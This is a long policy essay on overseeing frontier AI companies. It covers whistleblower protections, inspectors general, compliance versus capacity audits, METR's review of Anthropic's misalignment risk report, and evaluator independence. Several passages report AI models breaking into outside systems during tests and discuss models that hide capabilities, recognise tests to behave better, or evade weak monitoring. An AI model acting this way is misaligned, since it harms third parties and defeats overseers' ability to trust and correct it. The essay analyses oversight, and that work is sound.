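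Anonymity, confidentiality and protection from retaliation can each fail. An anonymous complaint is hard to investigate if it leaves out something important, although many hotlines now have an online inbox where investigators can ask the complainant questions. Anonymous complainants may also struggle to prove retaliation, because they have to show that the employer knew or suspected who they were. Confidentiality depends on the watchdog's discretion. Protection from retaliation is usually a right to sue, so it helps only after the employer has punished someone.

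### How an IG handles a complaint

An engineer at a federal agency who believes that a contractor is faking safety inspections can call the IG's hotline or fill in its online form. An analyst records the allegation and asks what evidence she has and whether the office may share her name. Federal law forbids the IG to disclose an employee's identity without consent unless the IG decides that disclosure is "unavoidable during the course of the investigation".

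The analyst then checks whether the matter falls within the IG's authority and whether the complaint is serious and specific enough to pursue. IGs usually assign alleged crimes and misconduct by senior officials to their own investigators. They refer most other complaints to an office inside the agency, which looks into the matter and reports back. The Defense Department's hotline normally allows 90 days for this.

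If the inspector general took the engineer's case, investigators might compare the inspection records with the contractor's time sheets, interview the inspectors and send any evidence of fraud to prosecutors. The engineer would learn that the case had closed, but she would often learn little about the findings because privacy law protects the people she accused.

IGs investigate only a small share of what they receive. In fiscal year 2014, the Homeland Security IG received about 16,000 complaints and opened 564 investigations, or roughly 3.5%. The Veterans Affairs IG, which received nearly 40,000 contacts a year around that time, said it could take up only about a tenth of them. Many callers have a benefits dispute or a grievance that belongs with a personnel office, and the IG can refer these complaints instead of investigating them. But a referral sends the complaint back to the organisation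 it is about, where a colleague may guess who made it.

### How often complaints hold up, and what happens to complainants

The best figures on how often complaints are substantiated come from companies. NAVEX, which runs hotlines for employers, found that its median customer received 1.57 reports per 100 employees in 2023, and that customers substantiated about 45% of the reports they investigated. They substantiated signed reports more often than anonymous ones. Investigators can question a named complainant more easily, and people with weak evidence may also be less willing to sign.

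At the median rate of hotline reporting, an AI company with 5,000 employees would receive about 80 reports a year. Most reports concern personnel matters such as harassment, so only a few might be about dangerous models. A director who saw only the total number of reports would learn little about safety.

A busy hotline is probably a good sign. In a 2020 study of more than a million reports at American listed companies, the accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch reported that companies whose employees used the hotline more later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less to settle them. Well-run companies may be better at both encouraging complaints and avoiding lawsuits, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that complaints mainly show how badly a company behaves.

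Estimates of retaliation vary widely. In a 2010 survey by the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employment disputes, about a third of federal employees who thought they had been identified as the source of a report said they had then experienced threats or reprisals. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a nonprofit, found that 79% of American employees who reported misconduct in 2020 said they had suffered retaliation, which it defined to include slights such as exclusion by colleagues. Investigators confirm far fewer cases. Ryan Sweazey cites a confirmation rate of 2.4% for reprisal complaints in the military. Surveys count some slights unrelated to the complaint, and investigators miss reprisals that managers disguise as reorganisations.

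The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that advises employees of AI companies, warns in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) that complaining internally may increase the risk of retaliation. It cites research by Kohn and colleagues which found that people who had complained internally accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. The figure does not establish that complaining internally is riskier, because most employees who report a problem tell someone inside the company first. They would make up most of the retaliation cases even if going outside were equally dangerous.

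AIWI's stronger argument is legal. The Supreme Court has held that the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform, protects whistleblowers from retaliation only if they have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission. An employee who gives the company a chance to fix the problem first may therefore have less protection than one who goes straight to the regulator.

### What an ombudsman does with complaints

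An IG's investigator usually tries to establish whether an allegation is true, while an ombudsman also looks for problems that many complaints share. In 2013 the UK's Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman published a report on ten patients who had died of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The hospitals had made similar mistakes, such as diagnosing the condition late. The report helped persuade the health service to act, and the body that writes its clinical guidance issued a guideline on sepsis in 2016.

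Some companies and universities have their own ombudsman, who is independent of management and keeps conversations confidential. The ombudsman normally listens to employees informally, explains their options and tells executives about recurring problems without naming anyone. At an AI company, engineers on four teams might each complain to the ombudsman that they had too little time to test a model. No single complaint would show misconduct, but together they would suggest that the release schedule was unsafe.

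This method suits employees who are worried but not ready to accuse anybody. Its main weakness is that executives can ignore the advice, particularly if nobody outside the company hears it. Confidentiality also has legal limits. In 1997 a federal appeals court refused to recognise a privilege that would have kept a company ombudsman's conversations with employees out of a lawsuit. Because an informal conversation may not count as a report, an employee who wants legal protection may need to make a formal complaint as well.

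### What California and the European Union require

California's SB-53 protects only "covered employees", those who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Under the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), a developer may not retaliate against these employees, or use a contract to silence them, if they have reasonable cause to believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. They can report this to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company.

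A large developer's anonymous channel must also give the complainant monthly updates on the investigation and the company's response. Many people who complain to an inspector general get less, and the updates would help an employee decide whether to report the problem outside the company. The directors, who hear about reports quarterly, can compare the complaint with the company's response.

If an employee sues, the law makes retaliation easier to prove. The employee must show that the report was probably a contributing factor in the punishment. The company then has to show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have punished the employee even without the report. A court can also order a temporary remedy while the case continues, and must consider whether the punishment would frighten other employees.

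The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds several holes in this scheme:

- The definition of a covered employee is unclear. It might include anyone who works on information security, or only some members of the safety team.
- The law does not protect outside evaluators. An earlier version protected contractors, but legislators removed them, according to a California State Assembly analysis.
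- Employees can use the anonymous channel in good faith, but need reasonable cause to claim protection from retaliation. Someone who raises a sincere but poorly supported concern could have no claim if the company identifies them.
- The state can fine a company only up to $10,000 for retaliating. A lawsuit by the employee would probably be a bigger deterrent.

European law requires most employers with at least 50 workers to have an internal reporting channel. The AI Office also takes reports directly through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, which people with a professional connection to an AI provider can use anonymously in any EU language. They can answer questions through a secure inbox without giving their names. According to the legal journal eucrim, the office aims to confirm receipt within seven working days, say within 14 whether it can handle the case, and give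 feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

The EU's protection against retaliation has applied to reports about breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. Before then, whistleblowers had to rely mainly on the office's promise of confidentiality. The protection covers employees, contractors and suppliers, but AIWI notes that their contracts must be under EU law. An engineer in San Francisco could use the European channel but would probably have to rely on American law if the company dismissed them.

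EU law can also protect someone who goes to the media in some cases, such as when an authority has failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger, whereas SB-53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure even in an emergency. Yet public warnings can be effective. Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher went public in September 2026 with fears that AI could escape human control, and American lawmakers responded by calling for new rules.

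### Danger that breaks no law

Employees of AI companies often worry about dangerous practices that are legal. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter objecting that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. They said ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because those laws focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in vested shares by refusing to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement when he left.

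Federal employees have broader protection, which covers reports of mismanagement and of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, as well as violations of law. Protections for AI employees vary much more.

| Law | Who is protected | Whether a legal danger counts |
|---|---|---|
| Federal employment law | Most federal employees | Yes, if it is substantial and specific |
| California's general law | Employees | No |
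| SB-53 | Covered employees | Only if it could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident |
| New York's general law | Current and former employees, and some contractors | Yes, if it is substantial and specific |
| EU whistleblower rules | Employees, contractors and suppliers with contracts under EU law | Not by itself, though the AI Act makes it illegal to neglect some dangers |
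| Proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees, and contractors | Yes, if it is substantial and specific |

SB-53's threshold excludes some serious dangers. As the Institute for Law & AI points out, a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify. Nor would a danger that could kill hundreds of people in separate incidents, or a large cyberattack in which a person directed the model. The number of people a new kind of model might harm is also hard to estimate, and an employee who guesses wrong could lose protection.

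The law also narrows the gap by requiring large developers to follow their published safety frameworks. Breaking a framework is therefore illegal, and any employee can report the breach to the authorities under California's general law. The same applies to a materially misleading public statement about catastrophic risk. But if a developer promises only to "consider" a safeguard, an employee may have no breach to report when the developer leaves it out. In Europe, the AI Act's duty to assess and reduce systemic risk also narrows the gap.

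In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) use the Hugging Face break-in to illustrate this gap in protection. They say it is unclear whether the law would have protected an OpenAI employee if one had foreseen the danger and warned a government body. They favour the standard for federal employees, which the U.S. Congress' proposed *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would extend to people who work on AI.

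The case of Teresa Chambers suggests that this standard would help but leave some doubt. In 2003 Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, told the Washington Post that a shortage of officers was making parks and a busy parkway less safe. No law set the right number of officers. The Interior Department dismissed her the following year, and she was not reinstated until 2011, after two appeals. The appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. A warning about too few traffic patrols does well on these factors, but a researcher's warning that a new training method may teach future models to hide their intentions could do badly, because nobody knows how likely the harm is or when it would occur.

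Protecting whistleblowers also does not ensure that anyone acts on their warnings. California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger involves no violation of the law, and would need staff who could judge whether the danger was real. The office has said it is hiring an AI expert, according to Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*.

### The federal bills

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with support from both parties in May 2025, and the Senate referred it to a committee. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* explains that whistleblowers would need only to have acted in good faith, not to prove that a company had broken the law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost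 always passes. A wider draft law, the Great American AI Act, includes its own version of these protections.

Sayidali and colleagues praise these proposals for protecting both internal and external reports. They also welcome a ban on contracts that force employees into private arbitration, where disputes stay out of public view.

In October three members of the House of Representatives introduced another bill, described in Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026). It would protect people who disclose wrongdoing at companies under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction. The bill would apply far beyond AI, but it may do less for an employee worried about a danger that breaks no law.

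### What the developers have published

In October 2024, OpenAI became the first frontier developer to publish its whistleblowing policy. OpenAI's 13-page *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) replaced that three-page version in January. It covers contractors as well as employees and states that they can report to an outside authority without informing the company first.

OpenAI's policy treats misconduct and safety concerns differently. The company aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and give an update within 30 days, and an investigator gathers documents and interviews people. For a safety concern, the compliance team asks experts whether the "right decision makers" had enough information, instead of opening a formal investigation. The team can then send the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

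The distinction is reasonable, because two competent researchers can disagree about a model without either having done anything wrong. But compliance staff may conclude that the appropriate people have already made the decision, and close the case. If those people are the problem, the employee has no stated right to appeal to the board committee.

AIWI called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive at any frontier developer and judged that it wholly or partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations about the old one. It also noted that the text doesn't commit OpenAI to the monthly updates or quarterly reports to directors that SB-53 requires, though OpenAI may provide them in practice. More fundamentally, at-will employees may be unable to enforce a company's promise not to retaliate, so the promise may add little to existing legal protection.

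Anthropic's published policy is narrower: it covers suspected breaches of the company's safety framework, while unpublished policies deal with other misconduct, according to AIWI. Employees can report anonymously to the responsible scaling officer through software from NAVEX. The policy seems to let outside research partners and evaluators use the channel, which is an advantage over SB-53. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* page lists two less formal routes: an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a forum for suggesting safety improvements.

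AIWI found that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their whistleblowing policies by January 2026. Four developers told the Future of Life Institute that they protect good-faith reports even if the employee is not certain of a violation (*Indicator Whistleblowing policies*, 2025). That is encouraging, but an employee deciding whether to trust a policy also needs to know who will read the complaint.

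### When the complaint reveals its author

On a small team, anonymity may be impossible. If only five people have seen a test result, a complaint about it must come from one of them or from someone they told. OpenAI says it cannot access the technical data that would identify an anonymous reporter, but managers might not need it. The Institute for Law & AI warns that companies can probably work out who made a report in many cases, and that SB-53 does not explicitly forbid them to try.

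In 2016 the chief executive of Barclays, Jes Staley, tried to identify the author of an anonymous letter criticising a senior employee he had recruited. The bank's security team helped him but failed to find the author. British regulators fined Staley £642,430 in 2018, although he kept his job. An AI company could similarly treat any attempt to unmask a complainant as misconduct, whether or not it succeeds.

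The EU rules protect the complainant's name and any information from which someone could deduce their identity. On a five-person team, the subject of the complaint alone could be enough to identify them. To avoid this, an investigator could examine the same tests across several teams in what looked like a routine audit. This takes longer, so it would be a poor choice if the company planned to release the model next week. In an urgent case, the complainant may have to accept being identified, and protection from retaliation becomes more important than secrecy.

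### When the complaint contains trade secrets

Some dangers are hard to explain without confidential details. For example, an employee who believes that a training method makes a model deceptive may have to describe the method to report it. OpenAI's policy lists disclosing confidential information to third parties without permission as misconduct, so an employee who chooses the wrong recipient may be investigated.

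A 2016 federal law gives people immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee who reports a danger that breaks no law may not qualify. SB-53 partly fills this gap in California by forbidding developers from using contracts to stop covered employees from reporting catastrophic risks to the authorities. It may not protect reports to members of Congress, because it does not define "federal authority".

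Intelligence employees can take classified complaints to an IG who has clearance to read them, as an officer did in 2019. An employee of an AI company could do something similar without removing any files, by telling an authority which records to request. This works only if the authority has the power to request them, as the AI Office does. An embedded evaluator could also look at the records on site if its terms let employees approach it freely, which Apollo's terms at OpenAI do not. AIWI's more limited service lets employees ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. This can help an employee decide whether a worry is reasonable, though the experts will not have seen the evidence.

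### Koch's case against self-policing

Karl Koch, who helps lead AIWI, argues that companies cannot be trusted to run their own complaint and disclosure systems. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah start from OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers two days after it signed the White House Accord, which promises outside evaluation. They conclude that OpenAI polices its safety staff but not its own conduct, and that a company under a voluntary system shares only what it wants.

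They also criticise how OpenAI disclosed its models' break-ins. The company announced its part in the Hugging Face breach only after Hugging Face had revealed it. Reports of other incidents followed, involving a German-language wiki, an Australian Medicare site and American government websites. OpenAI kept at least one of them quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. Altman admitted the company had "not been as fast as we would have liked".

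OpenAI replied, according to NPR, that the dismissals were about sensitive information and that its safety commitments stand. It has since started its programme of embedded assessments. There is also evidence that employees could speak openly, at least before the dismissals. Korbak and colleagues write in their letter that 394 OpenAI employees signed the Pacing the Frontier petition and that the company used to encourage disagreement.

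The record on disclosure supports Koch better than the disputed dismissals do, because outsiders learned of dangerous incidents before the company disclosed them. An earlier dismissal is just as hard to judge. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI dismissed a safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. The company said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies.

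In both cases, OpenAI judged the allegations itself. Under SB-53, an employee can get a court to examine the company's reasons, but only after losing their job and only if the law protects the concern they originally raised. Korbak and colleagues ask for written rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations, so that nobody has to guess what could get them dismissed. This is a simpler measure, and OpenAI could adopt it without waiting for a law.

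## Checking compliance or judging systemic risk

A watchdog that checks only compliance, meaning whether people followed the rules, has to set aside complaints about dangers that break no rule. Watchdogs can also ask about performance, meaning whether a programme worked, and about capacity, meaning whether the organisation has the people, systems and knowledge to cope with what is coming.

At a veterans' hospital, a compliance auditor might check whether clerks recorded waiting times correctly. A performance auditor would check whether patients saw a doctor soon enough, and a capacity auditor would check whether the hospital could handle the wounded from a new war. At an AI company, a compliance audit would check whether staff ran every test in the safety framework, and a performance audit would check whether the safeguards prevented harm. Most systemic risk falls under the capacity audit,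 which would check whether the same methods would still work on a much more capable model.

### Why IGs drift towards compliance

The political scientist Paul Light made much the same distinction in *Monitoring Government* (1993). Using interviews with former IGs and senior officials, he found that IGs did mostly compliance work. He attributed this mainly to political incentives.

Rule breaches are fairly easy to prove, because an auditor only has to compare the rule with what somebody did. They are also numerous, so an IG can report hundreds of findings and a total in dollars, and members of Congress can take credit for demanding action. The remedies are cheap and quick, and the person at fault is often junior. By contrast, an IG who reports that a department has too few skilled staff is in effect asking Congress and the White House for money, and may be criticising a programme they designed.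 Hiring and training those staff could take years, and nobody can count the failures they prevent.

Light's interviews are good evidence of how officials understood their incentives, but they are more than 30 years old. Later descriptions suggest that the pattern lasted. According to the Partnership for Public Service's *The Forward-Looking Inspector General* (2017), IGs traditionally approved programmes that complied with the law, even ineffective ones. When the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, discusses whether an IG has ever changed history, it mostly cites cases of individual wrongdoing, such as the bribery of Navy officers by a contractor known as Fat Leonard. A list of famous cases will favour individual wrongdoers, but the absence of any warning about a failing system is still notable.

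The drift may also affect the agencies. The Niskanen Center, another think tank, argues that too much attention to process makes officials follow procedure rigidly and avoid sensible risks. More watchdogs might make this worse. PA Times' *Defining Accountability in a Complex World* describes Light's worry that more auditors and "second-guessers" would strengthen accountability based on compliance.

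### Audits as rituals

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, described how an audit can begin with the right question and still end up revealing little. His book *The Audit Society* (1997) is about the spread of auditing through British public life in the 1980s and 1990s. Auditors can't inspect everything a large organisation does, so they examine its internal controls. The organisation learns what they look for and produces records that show the controls in good order, and the auditors check those records. Power called these exercises "rituals of verification" because they reassure the public without establishing much about the organisation's work. People tend to demand more auditing after an organisation with clean audits fails.

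Suppose an AI company wants to show that it tests its models for deception. It could require two managers to sign off on each set of tests, and an auditor could confirm that every signature was there. But the managers and the auditor might still not know whether the tests can detect a deceptive model.

Power bases his account on interpreting many cases, not on measurement, and it is hard to say what evidence would refute it. For example, an audit that finds nothing could be an empty ritual or an accurate report on a well-run organisation.

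### Bear Stearns and AIG

The 2008 financial crisis provides examples of both kinds of oversight. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) started a voluntary programme to supervise large investment banks, and five joined. SEC staff monitored each bank's capital (its cushion against losses) and liquidity (the cash it could raise to pay debts when they were due).

Bear Stearns met both requirements in March 2008, when its lenders panicked and it had to sell itself to JPMorgan Chase over a weekend. The liquidity rule assumed that a bank that lost its unsecured loans could still borrow against good collateral, but lenders refused even that. SEC staff had noticed how much the bank had borrowed and how heavily it had invested in mortgages but did not make it change course. That September the SEC's IG concluded that the collapse of a compliant bank cast doubt on the requirements themselves.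 The IG was right to question them, but did so six months too late. The SEC's chairman closed the programme the same month, saying that "voluntary regulation does not work".

GAO had looked beyond individual firms much earlier. In May 1994 it reported on derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. It warned that a few large dealers handled most of the trade and that the sudden failure of one could endanger the others and the financial system. GAO recommended that Congress bring dealers owned by insurance companies, which faced little federal oversight, under federal regulation. Congress instead exempted most of these contracts from regulation in 2000. In September 2008 the insurer AIG, which had sold huge amounts of protection against losses on mortgage investments, needed an $85 billion rescue from the Federal Reserve.

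GAO did not predict a mortgage crisis, and a watchdog that issues enough warnings will sometimes be right by chance. But GAO identified how one dealer's failure could spread, and found that the law left some dealers largely unsupervised. A watchdog can therefore resist the drift that Light described, although GAO had the advantage of studying a whole market for Congress with no checklist to complete. Its warning still achieved little because, as Light's account would suggest, the remedy was a new system of regulation that powerful people did not want.

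### What compliance checks do well

Two competent auditors who check the same rule should reach the same answer, and outsiders can verify that answer without trusting either auditor. Auditors may disagree about whether a company's safeguards are adequate, as METR's staff did about some of the evidence in their November assessment of Anthropic. Compliance checks are also fairer because people know the standard in advance. An evaluator with a vague mandate to judge adequacy could punish a company for missing a standard that nobody had written down, or let a persuasive executive talk them out of a finding.

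Rules can also cover many of the most important risks. Before its 2017 breach, Equifax's policy was to fix critical vulnerabilities within 48 hours. In 2015, the company's own auditors found more than 8,500 vulnerabilities that staff had left unfixed for too long. This ordinary compliance audit identified the kind of weakness that the hackers later used, but the company did not fully act on it.

The value of a compliance check therefore depends on the rule. If a safety framework forbids a release until a separate team has tried and failed to defeat the safeguards, an auditor can check something important. There is little to check if the framework only promises to "consider" such an exercise.

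### Passing an audit against a weak or looser framework

AI companies write their own safety frameworks and can change them. California's SB-53 lets a large developer change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company can therefore obey both its framework and the law while doing something its earlier framework forbade.

Nathan Calvin, of the AI policy group Encode, accuses Anthropic of loosening its rules in this way. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out his exchange with Dario Amodei. Calvin objects that version 3 of Anthropic's safety framework dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. He also objects that a separate "frontier compliance framework", which Anthropic published to comply with SB-53, is weaker and has no binding provisions on the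 company's internal use of its models. If he is right, an auditor could have failed Anthropic under the old framework for carrying on without enough assurance, but would have to pass the same conduct under the new one.

Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. This is reasonable up to a point, because a rule written before anyone understood a danger may turn out to be wrong. Outsiders lost a firm commitment, but version 3 also gave them evidence through the regular risk reports that METR now reviews. Still, flexibility makes compliance a poor measure of safety, because the company can adjust the standard when it becomes hard to meet.

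A company can also change its thresholds. Anthropic updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons before its August 2026 risk report. An auditor who only compared the company's results with the new thresholds would have no reason to examine whether they were better than the old ones. The research threshold was a doubling of the pace of progress, and METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed it.

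A narrow focus on procedure can also distort how a company explains an accident. After Anthropic's models attacked other organisations' systems during tests, the company told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", according to Calvin's list of complaints. Anthropic later retreated from this, and Amodei accepted that the company could have handled it better. A compliance auditor could have established that the tests were set up wrongly. It is harder to determine why the models used the opportunity to break into real systems, and whether a more capable model would do the same.

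### METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment argument

METR's October 2026 review is the clearest example of a watchdog judging a company's reasoning as well as its compliance. It covered part of Anthropic's 186-page August risk report on the models the company had on 15 July. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes one of them, Model 2, as unreleased but heavily used by staff. Anthropic had rated the risk from misalignment "very low" in February, but raised the rating to "low" in August because of the attacks during tests.

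Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports that rating with eight claims. In outline, the company argued that:

- its models were unlikely to have strong abilities that they were hiding
- the misalignment it knew about would probably do little harm
- severe misalignment that it had not noticed was very unlikely to affect a model's behaviour generally, and misalignment confined to particular situations would probably do little harm
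- monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model did misbehave, though Anthropic was less sure of this for a model that was misaligned in general
- it had considered the right threats, and the risk of somebody deliberately making a model misaligned was low

Anthropic also listed reasons it might be wrong. For example, its models might recognise tests more often than it believed and behave better during them. Dangerous abilities might also appear suddenly as models grow.

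Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed this argument for METR using only the internal version of the report, which included material not in the public one. They called their review "relatively lightweight", and it predated the deeper access that METR's embedded team received. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

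They nevertheless called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Passing a safety test lowers the estimated risk much more if the test is good at detecting misaligned models. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is seriously misaligned, and that an aligned model passes the company's tests 95% of the time. If a misaligned model can hide its intentions well enough to pass 80% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of misalignment only from 10% to about 8.6%. If a misaligned model would pass just 5% of the time, a pass lowers the chance to about 0.6%. In both cases, a compliance auditor would record that the company ran the tests and the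 model passed.

The table compares METR's judgements with the probable results of a compliance check of the same report.

| Subject | Probable result of a compliance check | METR's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Risk rating | Anthropic assessed the risk and published a rating about six months after the last one | "Low" is probably right |
| Supporting argument | Anthropic gave evidence for its claims and listed limitations | The models' limited capabilities are the main reason for reassurance |
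| Tests for misalignment | Staff ran the tests and reported the results | The methods might not detect a higher risk |
| Monitoring | Anthropic had monitoring systems and described them | Monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested |
| Overall | Pass | The report cannot confidently rule out misalignment |

A compliance check would have had some value. Anthropic disclosed several lapses in the same report, and Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists them, including an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. An auditor could have checked whether each lapse broke a rule and whether the company had fixed the cause. But those checks would not have shown that the case for safety depended mostly on the models not yet being capable enough to do great harm.

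That reason for reassurance will no longer hold as models improve. Anthropic's August rating could be correct even if the method behind it was unsuitable for the next model, and a reviewer would discover this only by asking a capacity question. A board would know from METR's review, but not from a pass alone, to ask for better tests and monitoring before the company's models became more capable.

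METR had reached similar conclusions twice before. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and disagreed mainly about how likely the company's alignment assessment was to catch a problem. In its May review of the February risk report, METR criticised a staff survey for its small sample and coarse questions. It also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before it could automate the work completely. Even a careful survey of whether the model could replace researchers would not have addressed that objection.

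All three reviews accepted Anthropic's conclusion about the risk. A sceptic could say that METR is too willing to supply reasons the company did not give. METR's judgement that the models' capabilities were limited is also hard for outsiders to check, which is a drawback of going beyond compliance.

### How to make a watchdog ask broader questions

Legislatures have tried putting the broader questions into the watchdog's mandate. Since 1983 British law has let the National Audit Office examine whether departments use money economically, efficiently and effectively, though not whether the government's policy goals are good ones. Since 2000 the IGs of large American agencies have had to describe their agency's most serious management and performance challenges each year. Many of these lists change little from year to year. That may be because the problems are hard to solve, but an annual list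 can also become a ritual of the kind Power described.

The European Code of Practice already requires assurance that a company's processes for managing systemic risk are adequate. An evaluator's contract could make this more precise by having the evaluator state in every report whether the company's methods would reveal a serious problem if one existed. The contract could also require the evaluator to keep checking the company against the previous version of its safety framework for a year after any change, so that the board can see which of the company's actions the old rules would have forbidden.

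A watchdog might also rotate themes, examining monitoring across the whole company one quarter, security the next and release decisions after that, much as British financial regulators review one subject across many firms. This would stop it from avoiding a difficult subject indefinitely. But a fixed rota could send auditors to look at security while the most urgent danger was in training, and staff, knowing the schedule, could tidy up before each review. Gomez and colleagues prefer to choose subjects by risk. A company could do that and still require the watchdog to explain to the board why any important subject had gone a year without review.

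Watchdogs can also get involved earlier. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Oversight Matters* encourages IGs to talk routinely with agency managers to identify risks and prevent failures. It also recommends keeping strict firewalls between IGs and agency leaders. An AI company would need something similar to keep evaluators from auditing their own advice.

Dario Amodei's description of embedded evaluators, quoted by Gyges, first lists verifying "adherence to safety practices and commitments", then reporting incidents and helping to assess alignment. Cotra thinks the emphasis on verification puts "the cart before the horse". In her view, companies' safety claims are too imprecise to prove or disprove, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. She wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, forming their own hypotheses about what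 could go wrong and finding ways to test them.

This suits a field where nobody yet knows what the rules should be, but it is slow. METR spent eleven weeks on its November assessment of Anthropic. At that rate, the same team could complete four or five such studies a year, so other people would have to check whether the company was following its existing rules.

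## Expertise and independence in staffing and funding

Judging whether a company's safety methods will work on its next model requires people who know how companies build such models, and most of these people learned this at one of a few companies. Evaluators may have worked for the company they are evaluating, own shares in it or hope for a job there. A watchdog may not understand the model if it excludes everyone with such ties, but it may be reluctant to find fault with the model if it hires them freely.

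The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how small the field is. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said he joined the board after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work for METR. AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been close-knit and that people from frontier companies are well suited to evaluating models. They are right about the skills, but having those skills doesn't remove the conflict of interest.

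### Person, payment and judgement

| Independence of | What it requires | How an evaluator might lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Person | No recent job, shares, close relative or job offer at the company | By discussing a job with the company during the assessment |
| Payment | Income that the company cannot cut off or tie to the findings | By relying on the company as a major customer |
| Judgement | Freedom to choose questions and methods and to write the conclusions | By softening a finding in order to be invited back |

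An evaluator can have one kind of independence without the others. A retired professor with no other ties to a company is not financially independent of it if the company pays for each report. A former employee now on a government salary may still be the company's harshest critic. Readers of a report care most about independence of judgement, but they can't observe it directly. Rules therefore mostly cover jobs, shares and fees, which outsiders can check.

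### How governments handle conflicts of interest

The law requires IGs to have certain professional qualifications, but they need not be experts in their agency's work. The Energy Department's IG, for example, need not know nuclear engineering. IGs employ career auditors and investigators on government pay scales and can hire outside experts for technical questions.

Federal criminal law bars executive branch employees, including an IG's staff, from working on a matter that would affect the finances of a company in which they, their spouse or their minor child own more than a small holding of shares. The ban also applies if they are negotiating for a job with the company. People hired from industry normally stay out of cases involving their former employer for a year, unless the agency decides that their help is worth the risk.

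Cooling-off periods limit which jobs examiners can take after they leave government. A 2004 law bars senior federal bank examiners from taking pay from a bank for a year after leaving if they recently had continuing responsibility for examining it. Congress passed the law after the lead examiner of Riggs Bank went to work there and a Senate inquiry found that Riggs had helped the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet hide money. However, cooling-off periods make the examiner's job less attractive to people who might later want to work in the industry.

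The closest government equivalent of an embedded evaluator is probably the resident inspector at a nuclear power plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally stations at least two inspectors at each site to work there every day. It limits their stay at one plant to seven years, so that they don't become too attached to the people they inspect, and bars them from owning shares in plant operators. The operators fund most of the commission's budget through compulsory fees, but they cannot choose their inspectors or withhold the fee after a bad report. An industry can therefore fund its inspectors without compromising their financial independence if it does not control the money.

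Resident inspectors can still miss serious damage. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid over several years, while inspectors were on site. Rotation would also be harder in AI because only a few organisations can do the work, and some of them, such as METR, already assess several companies.

### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

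The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies that new airliners are safe, but it has long let manufacturers' engineers make many of the necessary findings on its behalf. Those engineers know the design best, and in 2019 the FAA's acting head told a Senate committee that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

The FAA had previously appointed many of these engineers individually, but under a system Boeing joined in 2009, the company selected and managed them itself. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the new 737 MAX to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

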